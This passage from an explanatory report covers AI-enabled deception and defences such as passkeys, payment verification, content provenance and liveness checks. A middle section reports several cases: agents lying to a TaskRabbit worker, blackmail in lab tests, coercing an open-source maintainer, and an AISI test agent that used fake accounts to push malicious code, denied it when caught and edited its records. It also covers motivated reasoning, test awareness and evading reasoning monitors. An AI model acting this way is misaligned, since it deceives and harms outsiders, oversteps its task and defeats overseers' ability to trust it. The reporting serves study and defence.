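The university in Bethany and colleagues' trial had mandatory annual training, monthly fake phishing emails and weekly bulletins about scams. Even so, 463 of its 9,129 employees entered login details. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell how many more would have done so without these measures. The 34 who answered a questionnaire mentioned following the usual advice to check the sender's address and look for spelling mistakes, but the emails had correct spelling and an internal address. On average, these respondents rated the internal address 4.77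 out of 5 as a reason for trusting the email.

Employees can also help by reporting what they receive, since one alert person can protect everyone who gets the same email. Personalisation makes these reports less common and less useful. Among people in Francia and colleagues' survey who would not open the link, the share reporting the email fell from 37 percent at the lowest level of detail to 28 percent at the highest, while more people just deleted it. If every email is different, a report about Ruth's invitation doesn't help the security team find the one her colleague got, unless both use the same link or sender.

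### How much mail filters stop

Over 90 days, the university's filters blocked about 752,000 phishing emails, and its staff or software later removed another 41,000 from mailboxes. About 5 percent of the phishing that the university eventually recognised therefore got through at first, or roughly 450 emails a day. These figures exclude phishing that nobody recognised.

Click rates from experiments therefore need to be lowered to account for spam filters. Bethany and colleagues' test emails bypassed the filters, and Heiding and colleagues had to tone down their ordinary scam email before mail programs would accept it. If a filter stopped 95 percent of an attacker's emails and 10 percent of the rest were clicked, 0.5 percent of the emails sent would lead to a click. A filter might stop far fewer emails if their text were new.

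Language models can also filter phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious 381 emails were, and it caught 97 percent of the 363 phishing emails without flagging any of the 18 legitimate ones. Oddly, it caught every one of the nine experts' emails but only 81 percent of a set of everyday phishing. Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a detector that wrongly flagged one in ten would still have a 15 percent chance of passing them all.

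False alarms matter here, as they do with detectors for cloned voices, because legitimate email is far more common than phishing. The university delivered about 335,000 emails a day. If a detector caught 97 percent of the 450 phishing emails among them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, only about 12 percent of its warnings would be correct, and people soon ignore warnings that are usually wrong.

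Attackers can test their emails against the same models before sending them, or hide text in an email to mislead a model that reads it. A more basic limit, which Heiding and Lermen point out, is that a malicious email and an honest one can have identical wording. If Ruth gets real invitations to review papers, neither she nor a model can tell from the text which one is false. Heiding and Lermen favour verifying who the sender is. A login method that does not work on a copied page would protect Ruth's password even if she believed the email.

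## When AI agents deceive people without being told to

Phishing gangs, scam compounds and the Zurich researchers all used software to deceive people on purpose. An AI agent might also deceive people when its operator wants only something ordinary, such as a passed test. In Hertling's novel *Avogadro Corp*, a mail program deceives people to keep its project from being cancelled.

The argument that real software will behave like this has four premises:

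1. The agent pursues a goal over many steps.
2. People control something it needs, such as a password, a payment or an approval.
3. Deceiving them sometimes works.
4. Nothing in its training reliably rules deception out.

If all four are true, some agents will sometimes deceive people. An agent can do this without being conscious, disliking anyone or wanting anything for itself. The argument doesn't establish how often this will happen, so that has to come from tests and incidents.

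The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a much stronger version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed social manipulation among six skills that a machine far cleverer than people might have. It could use this skill to recruit human supporters or persuade its guards to let it out. He also argued that almost any final goal would give such a machine reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, and manipulation would help it do both.

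Some critics doubt that a language model pursues anything, since its goal comes from the operator's instructions and ends with the task. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could consist of many services that each do a bounded job, with no single agent that has long-term aims. This is a good reply to the claim that an AI would scheme for years. It is less effective against the weaker claim that an agent may deceive people to complete an assigned task, because an agent can tell many lies even when its goal comes from an operator and lasts only a day or two.

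Most tasks don't require an agent to get anything from a stranger. Engineers can also give an agent the access it needs, or cut it off from anyone it might try to manipulate. The operator therefore partly controls whether an agent has to go through people to reach its goal, though an operator who allows open internet access may not foresee whom the agent will encounter.

The experiments on phishing and online friendship leave little doubt that deception sometimes works, but honesty often works too. An agent with a useful bug fix, for example, has no reason to lie about it. Lying becomes useful when the agent seeks something an informed person would refuse, such as permission to add malicious code. Getting caught also does less harm to a program than to a person with a reputation, because the program can carry on under another name.

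The premise about training is the most disputed. AI companies train their models to be honest, and the models usually are, but the argument requires only occasional failures. If agents carried out ten million tasks a day and deceived someone in one of every 10,000, they would deceive people 1,000 times a day. Companies also reward the same models for finishing difficult tasks, and a model that is honest in short conversations may behave differently at the five-hundredth step of a task that is going badly.

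### Early tests

In early 2023, the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 before its release. OpenAI's system card describes how the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, to solve one of the puzzles websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

GPT-4 came up with the lie without being told to, but people supplied much of the plan around it. A researcher suggested TaskRabbit, operated the site on the model's behalf and asked the model to write out its reasoning. In that reasoning, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. A single exchange is not enough to estimate how often the model would lie.

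Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models by giving them control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Nobody had suggested blackmail, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

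The scenario came close to suggesting blackmail. The affair and the shutdown appeared near each other in a small set of emails, and the story ruled out milder responses. Anthropic acknowledged both problems. It also found that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail 55 percent of the time when the model wrote that the situation was real, and 6.5 percent of the time when it wrote that the situation was a test. This result doesn't support the idea that models misbehave only in situations they identify as tests, though what a model writes about its situation doesn't prove what it would do in a real one.

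Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, were sceptical of this whole line of work. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues compared it to the ape-language research of the 1970s, which had made too much of striking anecdotes. They asked for proper control conditions and less use of human terms to describe what models want. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran further simulations on models from six companies, but it was again looking for bad behaviour under conditions it had designed.

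### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, in a case outside the laboratory, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project had reserved that job for human newcomers. The agent looked into his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Anthropic interpreted this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

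The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said they had supervised the agent very little, had not told it to attack Shambaugh and had not read the post before it appeared. The operator also released the agent's standing instructions, which included having strong opinions and not backing down. The instructions didn't include attacking a volunteer, but they make the attack less surprising. The operator has an obvious motive to blame the software, so it isn't certain that the attack was the agent's own idea.

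MJ Rathbun did not hide that it was a program, so its coercion did not involve identity deception. Five months later, an agent in a British test both researched its targets and used fictitious people.

### Thirty-four hours on GitHub

The test was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent has to break into a simulated company network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models, on an old simulated network and a new one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

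Most of them were part of one effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which lasted 34 hours according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). After permitted methods failed, the agent searched the internet for anything related to the exercise. It found a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, whose name matched a word in the exercise's theme. That led it to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the simulated network's records. Neither developer was connected to AISI.

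The agent decided to hide malicious code in software that one of them maintained. It expected a machine in the exercise to install the next version automatically, which would give the agent control of it. If the plan had worked, it would also have compromised the computers of other people who downloaded the program.

The agent first researched both maintainers and used records of their past work to estimate when its target would be online. Then it submitted the malicious code along with a genuine bug fix. A second account, posing as a user of the software, said it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and the first account thanked it for its independent verification. The agent also sent the maintainers files under invented names. Some contained malicious code, and others were meant to persuade them to accept the change. The complainers who pressed XZ Utils' maintainer had played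 a similar part, but somebody presumably intended that deception.

A member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malicious. The agent denied this and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the agent also called the problems an "honest mistake" and pretended to fix them while trying to add malicious code again. It considered adopting a new identity. The maintainer rejected the change, and the agent kept going until the run reached its limit.

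The invented reviewer failed because someone could check the code itself without relying on anyone's word. A request to change a supplier's bank details gives the recipient nothing similar to check. AISI's investigation found no real-world harm, but AISI thinks that even when people could check the code, the margin of safety was sometimes narrow and depended on their vigilance.

XenoSpectrum reports smaller deceptions among the eight other Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions. These included a fake payment confirmation page for spreading malware and, in five runs, attempts to slip instructions to AI programs that might review the code. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts.

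### How far the conditions explain it

AISI had deliberately given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the filters that AI companies use to block cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The public cannot use the models in that form. The agents didn't break out of the test environment. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone or avoid social engineering, because its staff thought models trained to behave well wouldn't need such instructions.

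Some task prompts also mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, so the agent had no permitted way to succeed. In seven of ten Mythos 5 runs with this error, the agent attacked the forbidden network anyway, according to XenoSpectrum. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but it also found agents doing so when the instructions were sufficient to solve the task as intended.

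These conditions explain why an agent could reach GitHub and why it might look for an unusual route, but not why it invented a satisfied customer. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". Like Minsky's servant, a genie delivers what its master asked for by means the master would never have chosen. Mythos 5 stayed on its assigned task throughout, so the incident supports the argument from borrowed goals and is no evidence that the agent had ambitions of its own.

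Counting actions exaggerates the difference between the models because one agent can take a dozen, so it is better to count affected runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives nine affected runs out of 43 for Mythos 5, or 21 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol had one out of 35, or 3 percent. These rates are still a poor comparison because AISI hasn't shown that the two models faced the same conditions, and runs aren't independent if an agent finds accounts left by an earlier one.

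### Telling the agent that its victim is real

On 23 October 2026, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis based on replaying the incident. An agent on a long task eventually runs out of space for text, so it writes a summary of its work and continues from that. Researchers can edit the summary to change what the agent has apparently learned, then see whether it acts differently.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, working for AISI, started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced misleading words in the agent's summary, such as "persona" for a real person, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real human unconnected with the exercise. They then either let the agent continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer and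 the rules.

Once the researchers had added about four facts about the victim, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 facts, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

In the main experiment, the questions and the attacks were separate continuations of the same notes, so the run that called an attack harmful was not the run that carried it out. A direct question seems to have prompted a judgement that the task did not. Press accounts have made the model's behaviour sound more brazen than it was. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, for example, describes a model that agreed an attack would be harmful and then carried it out.

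Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 percent of the runs that continued the attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, often along with a statement that the people were simulated. The rest continued the attack without mentioning real harm.

Five other models (Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) frequently continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never did. But these models had inherited Mythos 5's notes and half-finished plan, and the researchers counted preparing for an attack as continuing it, so the result is weak evidence about whether the others would have thought of the plan themselves. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear gap between their answers and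 their actions.

Anthropic's replays also measured how often a model would start the attack. From one point in the record, Mythos 5 began it in 83 percent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports what happened when researchers added a warning to the model's notes that its actions could hurt real people:

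| When the warning came | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 83% started | 13% started |
| During the attack | 2% stopped | 5% stopped |

This probably explains why AISI's 16 statements had no effect on whether Mythos 5 continued. The agent received them when its plan was ready and it was about to submit the code, so AISI was testing whether it would turn back. Anthropic calls the effect "momentum". The agent treated its strategy as sound in its progress notes, and each step made it less responsive to evidence that the strategy was harmful. An operator who wants to prevent such an attack should state the limits at the start, though Mythos 5 still began the attack 13 percent of the time after a warning.

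### Reasons that lead to the same conclusion

Mythos 5 often justified its attack by stating that the maintainer was part of the exercise. This was an understandable first guess, because the network it had been told to attack was simulated, but it accepted weak evidence as confirmation. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 types of justification they considered clearly invalid.

- The project contained a file called CLAUDE.md, which gives instructions to an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was a program, but human programmers use such assistants all the time.
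- The clocks and certificates gave the year as 2026, which it treated as evidence of an artificial world. It was 2026.
- A responsible test would never require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. This assumes that the test required the attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. Every invalid justification they saw supported the view that the maintainer was simulated rather than real. This is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because the maintainer was real, and people also tend to find better arguments for true conclusions than for false ones. The comparison between models is more persuasive. Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability can't explain them.

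The researchers suspect that training rewarded the models for reaching conclusions that let them finish tasks, regardless of the evidence. They have only indirect support for this, because they don't know the details of the training. They also rely heavily on the reasoning that models write down before acting, which may not reflect what determines the action.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in an earlier incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python programs. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the record to make this clearer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

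Such reasoning could also mislead the people or programs that supervise an agent. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have flagged the conduct in AISI's test. But in one of Anthropic's own earlier incidents, an after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model had described its actions as harmless in its reasoning. A fraudster's private messages usually reveal that he knows he is lying, but an agent's reasoning may not reveal this if the agent has written a convincing excuse for its actions.

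### One hundred simulated challenges

Because a replay tests models on only one unusual set of notes, AISI's researchers generated 100 different scenarios to see whether the behaviour was more general. In each scenario, an agent had a cybersecurity challenge with a specified target and had already failed several times. The simulation then gave it opportunities to attack somebody outside the challenge, often the maintainer of free software. The researchers recorded how far each agent went, starting with investigating an outsider, then creating a fake identity, influencing a human reviewer, and finally trying to deliver malicious code.

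| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
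| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

The zeros at the bottom for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have different causes. Opus 5.5 usually held back because it judged an attack to be wrong or outside its task, whereas GPT-5.5 usually didn't expect to succeed. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might go ahead, and OpenAI's two later models did attack more often. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs. It had already created a fake identity in 27 percent of them.

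GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent is the hardest number to interpret. In 89 percent of runs, the model correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. If it attacked because it had worked out that nobody could be hurt, it might behave better on the real internet, and the test would overstate the danger. AISI left the model out of its main replay analysis for this reason. Astra's attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

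However, a model's statement that it is in a simulation is poor grounds for reassurance. Mythos 5 made such statements about real people in July. OpenAI also found signs that models believed they were in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic, where they were doing real work. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it recognised the simulation.

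### Why did newer models behave better?

The rate at which Anthropic's models attempted to deliver malicious code fell from 60 percent in Mythos 5 to 1 percent or less in Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found a large improvement but disagree about the cause. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested.

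A model that suspects researchers are checking its conduct has a reason to be careful, whereas one that thinks its victims are fake may feel free to attack. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a check in only 2 percent of runs, and the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. When asked the purpose of the exercise, Mythos 5 named it 45 percent of the time, and the newer models did better.

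The newer models mostly wrote that they held back because an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which gives some support to Anthropic's explanation. But a model that suspects its conduct is being tested would have good reason to write the same thing. Based on its reading of replays, AISI also thinks that Opus 5.5's clean record may be partly due to awareness of being tested, because that awareness generally led the model not to attack.

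Both explanations could be partly right, and the published rates aren't enough to tell them apart. Researchers could compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which the same model doesn't, but a model may suspect a test without writing that down. Making the simulations harder to recognise would be better, and AISI is trying to do this. It is also giving METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the transcripts for a separate review.

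Newer models may make this harder. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

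## Verifying a person, a message or a recording

Good defences against impersonation require something the deceiver cannot supply, so nobody has to judge how genuine a person or message seems. The code check that defeated Mythos 5's invented reviewer worked this way. People are mediocre at judging genuineness and can't tell when they are getting it wrong. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants correctly classified 79 percent of real videos and 72 percent of deepfakes, and were equally confident about both. NIST's definition of phishing resistance likewise requires a login method to protect secrets "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person logging in.

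### Logging in with a passkey

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys. It works like this:

1. When Maria sets one up, her phone or a hardware key creates a private key and a matching public key for that site alone. The site receives only the public key.
2. At each login, the site sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
3. Her browser notes the address of the site she is really on, and her device looks for a key made for that address.
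4. She approves with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the challenge and the address together.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key.

W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the web standard behind passkeys, lets only the site that created a credential use it. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) gives the example of a user who lands on g00gle.com instead of google.com. The user may not notice the zeros, but the device has no key for that address, so it signs nothing.

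This would have stopped the theft of Maria's session. The fake page that fooled her could have relayed a one-time code as easily as a password. NIST doesn't count typed codes as phishing-resistant, because nothing ties the code to the session where the user enters it. With a passkey, the fake page could pass along the real site's challenge but would get no signature to send back. Eurasia Review's *The World Is Going Passwordless* describes a real case from July 2022, when three employees of the internet company Cloudflare typed their passwords into a fake login page. The attacker tried the passwords on the real system but couldn't log in, because Cloudflare also required a physical security key.

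Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026), in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, reviewed the known attacks on passkeys and concluded that the claim of phishing resistance largely holds. Successful attacks take substantial effort and resources.

One remaining risk is where the key is stored. Many passkeys synchronise between a user's devices through a cloud account, so they survive a lost phone, but *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) points out that their safety then depends on how well the provider protects that account. A key that never leaves one device avoids this problem, but a user who loses the device has to go through account recovery.

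Passkeys also protect less when a site keeps its old login methods. Cloudflare required the security key, but most sites offer a passkey alongside a password, so an attacker can use a fake page that asks only for the password.

Passkey use is growing quickly from a modest base. In an April 2026 survey of 11,000 regular internet users, reported in FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026 Global Consumer and Workforce Report* (2026), 75 percent said they had enabled a passkey on at least some accounts. However, passkeys made up only 36 percent of successful logins at the large consumer services that shared such data, up from 26 percent a year earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Passkeys move from availability to everyday use, FIDO Index finds*. The password manager Dashlane found lower shares at individual sites, from 28 percent at Google to 8 percent at eBay, as Infosecurity Magazine's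 *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* reports. Bhardwaj and Sastry scanned the 100,000 most popular websites and found support at 20 percent of the top 100 but only 6.9 percent of those ranked between 50,000 and 100,000. Much of that support was indirect, through buttons such as "Sign in with Google".

The FIDO Alliance promotes passkeys, so its figures call for some caution, but they suggest that passkeys save time. Passkey logins succeeded 93 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for passwords and older forms of multi-factor login, and took 27 seconds less on average. All eight services that measured phishing reported fewer successful attacks after adopting passkeys.

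None of this helps if the real user lets the attacker in. In the third quarter of 2026, attackers posing as IT staff talked employees at several organisations into opening remote-access sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Fake IT help desk callers got by on little more than names* (2026). One of these attacks ended in ransomware. The callers seemed to know little beyond names and email addresses. A passkey would not have stopped them, because the employees had already logged in when they gave the callers control of their computers.

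### Which check stops the payment

Ben faces the same problem. Even if every login at his company is secure, he can still be tricked into sending the money. Suppose he receives another request to pay a supplier's bill into a new account. The attacker may be using Maria's mailbox, as before, or the supplier's, in which case Maria believed the email and passed the request on.

| Ben's check | Attacker in Maria's mailbox | Attacker in the supplier's mailbox |
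|---|---|---|
| Looks at the sender's address | Passes | Passes |
| Replies to ask whether it is genuine | The attacker confirms it | Maria honestly confirms it |
| Calls Maria on the directory number | Stops it | Maria honestly confirms it |
| Calls the supplier on the number in the signed contract | Stops it | Stops it |
| Asks a colleague to approve after reading the same emails | Probably passes | Probably passes |

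Only the call to the supplier works in both cases, because only the supplier knows where its bank account is. Ben should therefore call whoever has direct knowledge of the fact he is checking, who may not be the person who sent the message. He also needs a phone number that predates the request.

Approval by two people helps only if the second person checks something separately. Suppose each approver misses one fraud in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss one in 25. If the second approver reads the same thread and trusts Ben, the pair will still miss nearly one in five. A better rule is to require the second approver to make the phone call.

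Some banks tie an approval to one amount and one recipient, so a thief cannot change the payment afterwards. Eurasia Review recommends this for large payments. But it wouldn't protect Ben, who would see the new account number on his screen and approve it because he believes the story.

Calling takes little time if the company limits it to changes of bank details. A firm with 100 such changes a year that spends ten minutes on each would use about 17 hours. That staff time would cost far less than the average loss in the Singapore cases.

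Families seldom have a directory or a contract to consult, but they can agree on a code word. A voice clone can imitate a daughter's voice, but it doesn't give an impostor the word she and her parents chose. The word should not be a pet's name or anything else that a search could find. The person receiving the call must be the one to ask for it, because an impostor who asks first could learn the word and use it on another relative. A frightened daughter may also forget the word, so the family needs a second check, such as hanging up and calling her usual number.

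Companies can do something similar. IT Brew's *How a human touch (and donuts) can help fight IT imposters* (2026) quotes a consultant who recommends a regularly changed phrase that employees can ask for when someone claims to be from IT. Changing the phrase limits the damage from a leak, but a phrase that the whole staff knows is hard to keep secret, and if the company sends it out by email, an intruder who is reading the mail will learn it too.

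### Talking the help desk into a reset

People who lose their phones may lose their passkeys too, so every service needs another way to let them back in, and attackers also use it. In an advisory updated in July, the FBI (2025) and its partners describe a criminal group known as Scattered Spider, which targets large companies and the help desks they hire.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Inside the Scattered Spider Playbook* summarises how the British retailer Co-op described such an attack to Parliament. In 2025 the attackers posed as an employee, answered several security questions correctly and got the help desk to reset the employee's account. Co-op detected malicious activity on the account about an hour later. In the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts, the group reportedly chose an employee on LinkedIn before calling the help desk.

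Security questions fail because they test facts about a person that software can now collect easily. Persistence also helps attackers. TechRadar's *Identity is the new battleground* reports that the same attacker may call repeatedly, changing his voice or claimed identity each time. If staff wrongly approve one fraudulent call in 20, an attacker who calls 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). Individual calls may look unremarkable, so a help desk should also count the reset requests for each account.

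The help desk can call the employee back on the number in the company's records, but she can't answer if she has lost her phone. A thief may also have persuaded the phone company to move her number to his own SIM card. NIST classes codes sent over the telephone network as a "restricted" method, partly because such methods become weaker as attacks improve. A spare security key kept in a drawer is better, since the caller must have the key to pass the check. Without one, the help desk can ask the employee's manager to vouch for her in person, or wait until she reaches an office.

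These checks will sometimes lock a real employee out of her work while she is abroad, and the pressure to make an exception will be strongest when the caller sounds most desperate. A temporary exception can also become a lasting weakness, and Eurasia Review cites the 2024 takeover of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's account on X as an example. One compromise is to immediately restore only enough access to read email, and to delay payments and changes to login settings for a day.

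### Signed email and signed calls

Other methods authenticate the channel. A company's mail server can sign outgoing messages with a private key, and the company publishes the matching public key in its domain's records. The recipient's mail system checks whether the signature is valid and whether the signing domain matches the visible sender address. If both checks pass, a server with the domain's key sent the message and nobody has changed the signed parts.

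These checks make it hard to forge an address at a domain that enforces them, as Jagatic and colleagues did in friends' names in 2005. They don't expose the email from Maria's hijacked account, because her company's own server would sign it. They also don't expose a lookalike domain, because an attacker who registers one can sign his mail correctly. A failed check is suspicious but not conclusive, since mailing lists and forwarding can break the signature on a legitimate message.

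Phone companies can sign calls in a similar way. The caller's company attaches a signed statement about whether the customer has the right to use the number, and the recipient's company verifies it. This makes it harder for a scammer with a cloned voice to make a relative's number appear on the screen. But older network equipment drops the signature, so legitimate calls often arrive without one. A fraudster who calls from his own number can also have a valid signature, because the signature doesn't verify who is speaking.

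### Records of where a picture came from

People may share a recording many times before anyone questions it, so its history needs to be stored with the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for this. A camera or editing program attaches a manifest, a signed set of statements about where the file came from, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. The signature also covers a digest of the file, so verification normally fails if the file is changed later.

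*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains that a valid credential shows that the listed signer signed it and that nobody has since altered the content or the statements. It doesn't show that the content is true. For example, if someone photographed a fake picture on a screen with a camera that signs its photos, the signature would still be valid. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) argues that promoters have sometimes overstated what the standard delivers, and that the file check ignores changes in certain parts of the file (the "exclusion range").

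| What the viewer finds | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A valid credential | The named signer made these statements about this file | Whether the signer is honest and the scene was real |
| A credential that fails the check | Something changed after signing | What changed, and whether it matters |
| No credential | Almost nothing at present | Whether there ever was one |
| No credential, but a watermark leads to a stored one | An earlier version had this history, and the credential has since come off | Who removed it, and what else they changed |

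Taking a screenshot removes a file's credential, and so do many social media sites when a user uploads the file. A viewer usually can't tell whether a credential was removed or never existed. *Media Integrity and Authentication* suggests combining credentials with watermarks, which are embedded in the picture and survive most processing.

How suspicious a missing credential should look depends on how common credentials are. Suppose a fraction *c* of genuine pictures reach viewers with credentials intact, and no fakes do. A missing credential then multiplies the odds of a fake by

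1 / (1 − *c*)

At 5 percent coverage that is 1.05, which is practically no evidence. At 50 percent it is 2, and at 99 percent it is 100. Stripping keeps *c* low even when many cameras sign. If 60 percent of genuine pictures start with a credential and nine in ten of those lose it on the way, *c* is only 6 percent. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) likewise argues that treating absence as suspicious makes sense only if nearly all content carries credentials, which requires a stable, cooperative network of sites.

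Credentials that record where a file came from are still far from universal on the web. The first consumer camera to attach them, a Leica, appeared in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Adobe's software and various image generators now attach them too, and browsers and platforms are adding ways to check them, but the scheme is voluntary and most ways of uploading a file still remove the credentials. For now, the scheme is most useful to someone who wants to prove where a picture came from, such as a news agency, and does little to catch someone who wants to hide it.

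### A document and a live face

Banks and employers often have to identify a stranger with whom they share no key or code word and whose phone number they don't already have on file. In a typical remote check, the applicant photographs an identity document and then her own face. Software examines the document, compares its portrait with the face, and looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera. If the document has a chip, the software may also be able to read data signed by the issuing state, which is much harder to forge than a printed page.

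A remote identity check is supposed to show that the document is genuine, that the person on camera is its owner, and that the owner is there now. The last part is the weakest because the software receives only a video stream. In a presentation attack, an impostor holds something up to a real camera, such as a photograph, a screen or a mask. In an injection attack, the impostor replaces the camera's output with synthetic video before it reaches the software, so there may be no paper edge or screen glare to detect.

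Tests have been slow to reflect this difference. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) points out that video injected through a virtual camera falls outside ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing defences against presentation attacks. A product can therefore do well on that standard without being tested against injected video. Buyers should ask for separate injection tests, which a European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, has covered since 2024.

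### Asking the face to move

In a live challenge, the verifier asks the person on camera to do something unpredictable, such as turning her head or covering her mouth. A prerecorded video, which the Arup fraudsters apparently used, cannot respond. A real-time face swap copies the movements of the person behind it, so it can follow the instruction, but an unusual pose may cause visible errors.

Firc and colleagues tested whether it does. Six volunteers recorded 108 video sessions, appearing as themselves in 36 and with another person's face in 72, using two face-swapping programs. In each session, the volunteer sat still for two seconds, then made a random series of gestures. A detector that had not been trained on either program scored each part.

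The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.878 while people sat still and rose to 0.988 when averaged over the gestures. The first five gestures worked almost as well as the full series.

| Action | AUC against the first program | AUC against the second program |
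|---|---|---|
| Sitting still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turning or leaning | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

With six people, most differences in the table could be chance. The clearest difference is that covering the face worked worse than sitting still against the second program. That program was running with a feature that preserves objects in front of the face, but the researchers did not test it with the feature off, so they can't be sure of the cause. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the popular advice to ask a caller to wave a hand in front of his face. Earlier research had found such challenges effective against older software, and a trick that exposes current programs may wrongly reassure people once the software improves.

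The fakes were also slower, by a median of about one second per action. Part of that delay came from the software and would shrink on a faster computer. The experiment covered only faces, but similar challenges are possible for voices, such as asking a caller to whisper or sing.

The complete system let through 2 of the 72 fakes and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions, or 11 percent. With so few sessions, the true rejection rate could be anywhere from 4 to 25 percent. The researchers also discarded sessions that ran out of time, so the figure excludes people who struggled to finish. The volunteers were between 24 and 51 and came from one broad ethnic group, so the results don't show how well the system would work for a man of 80 or somebody who can't raise an arm.

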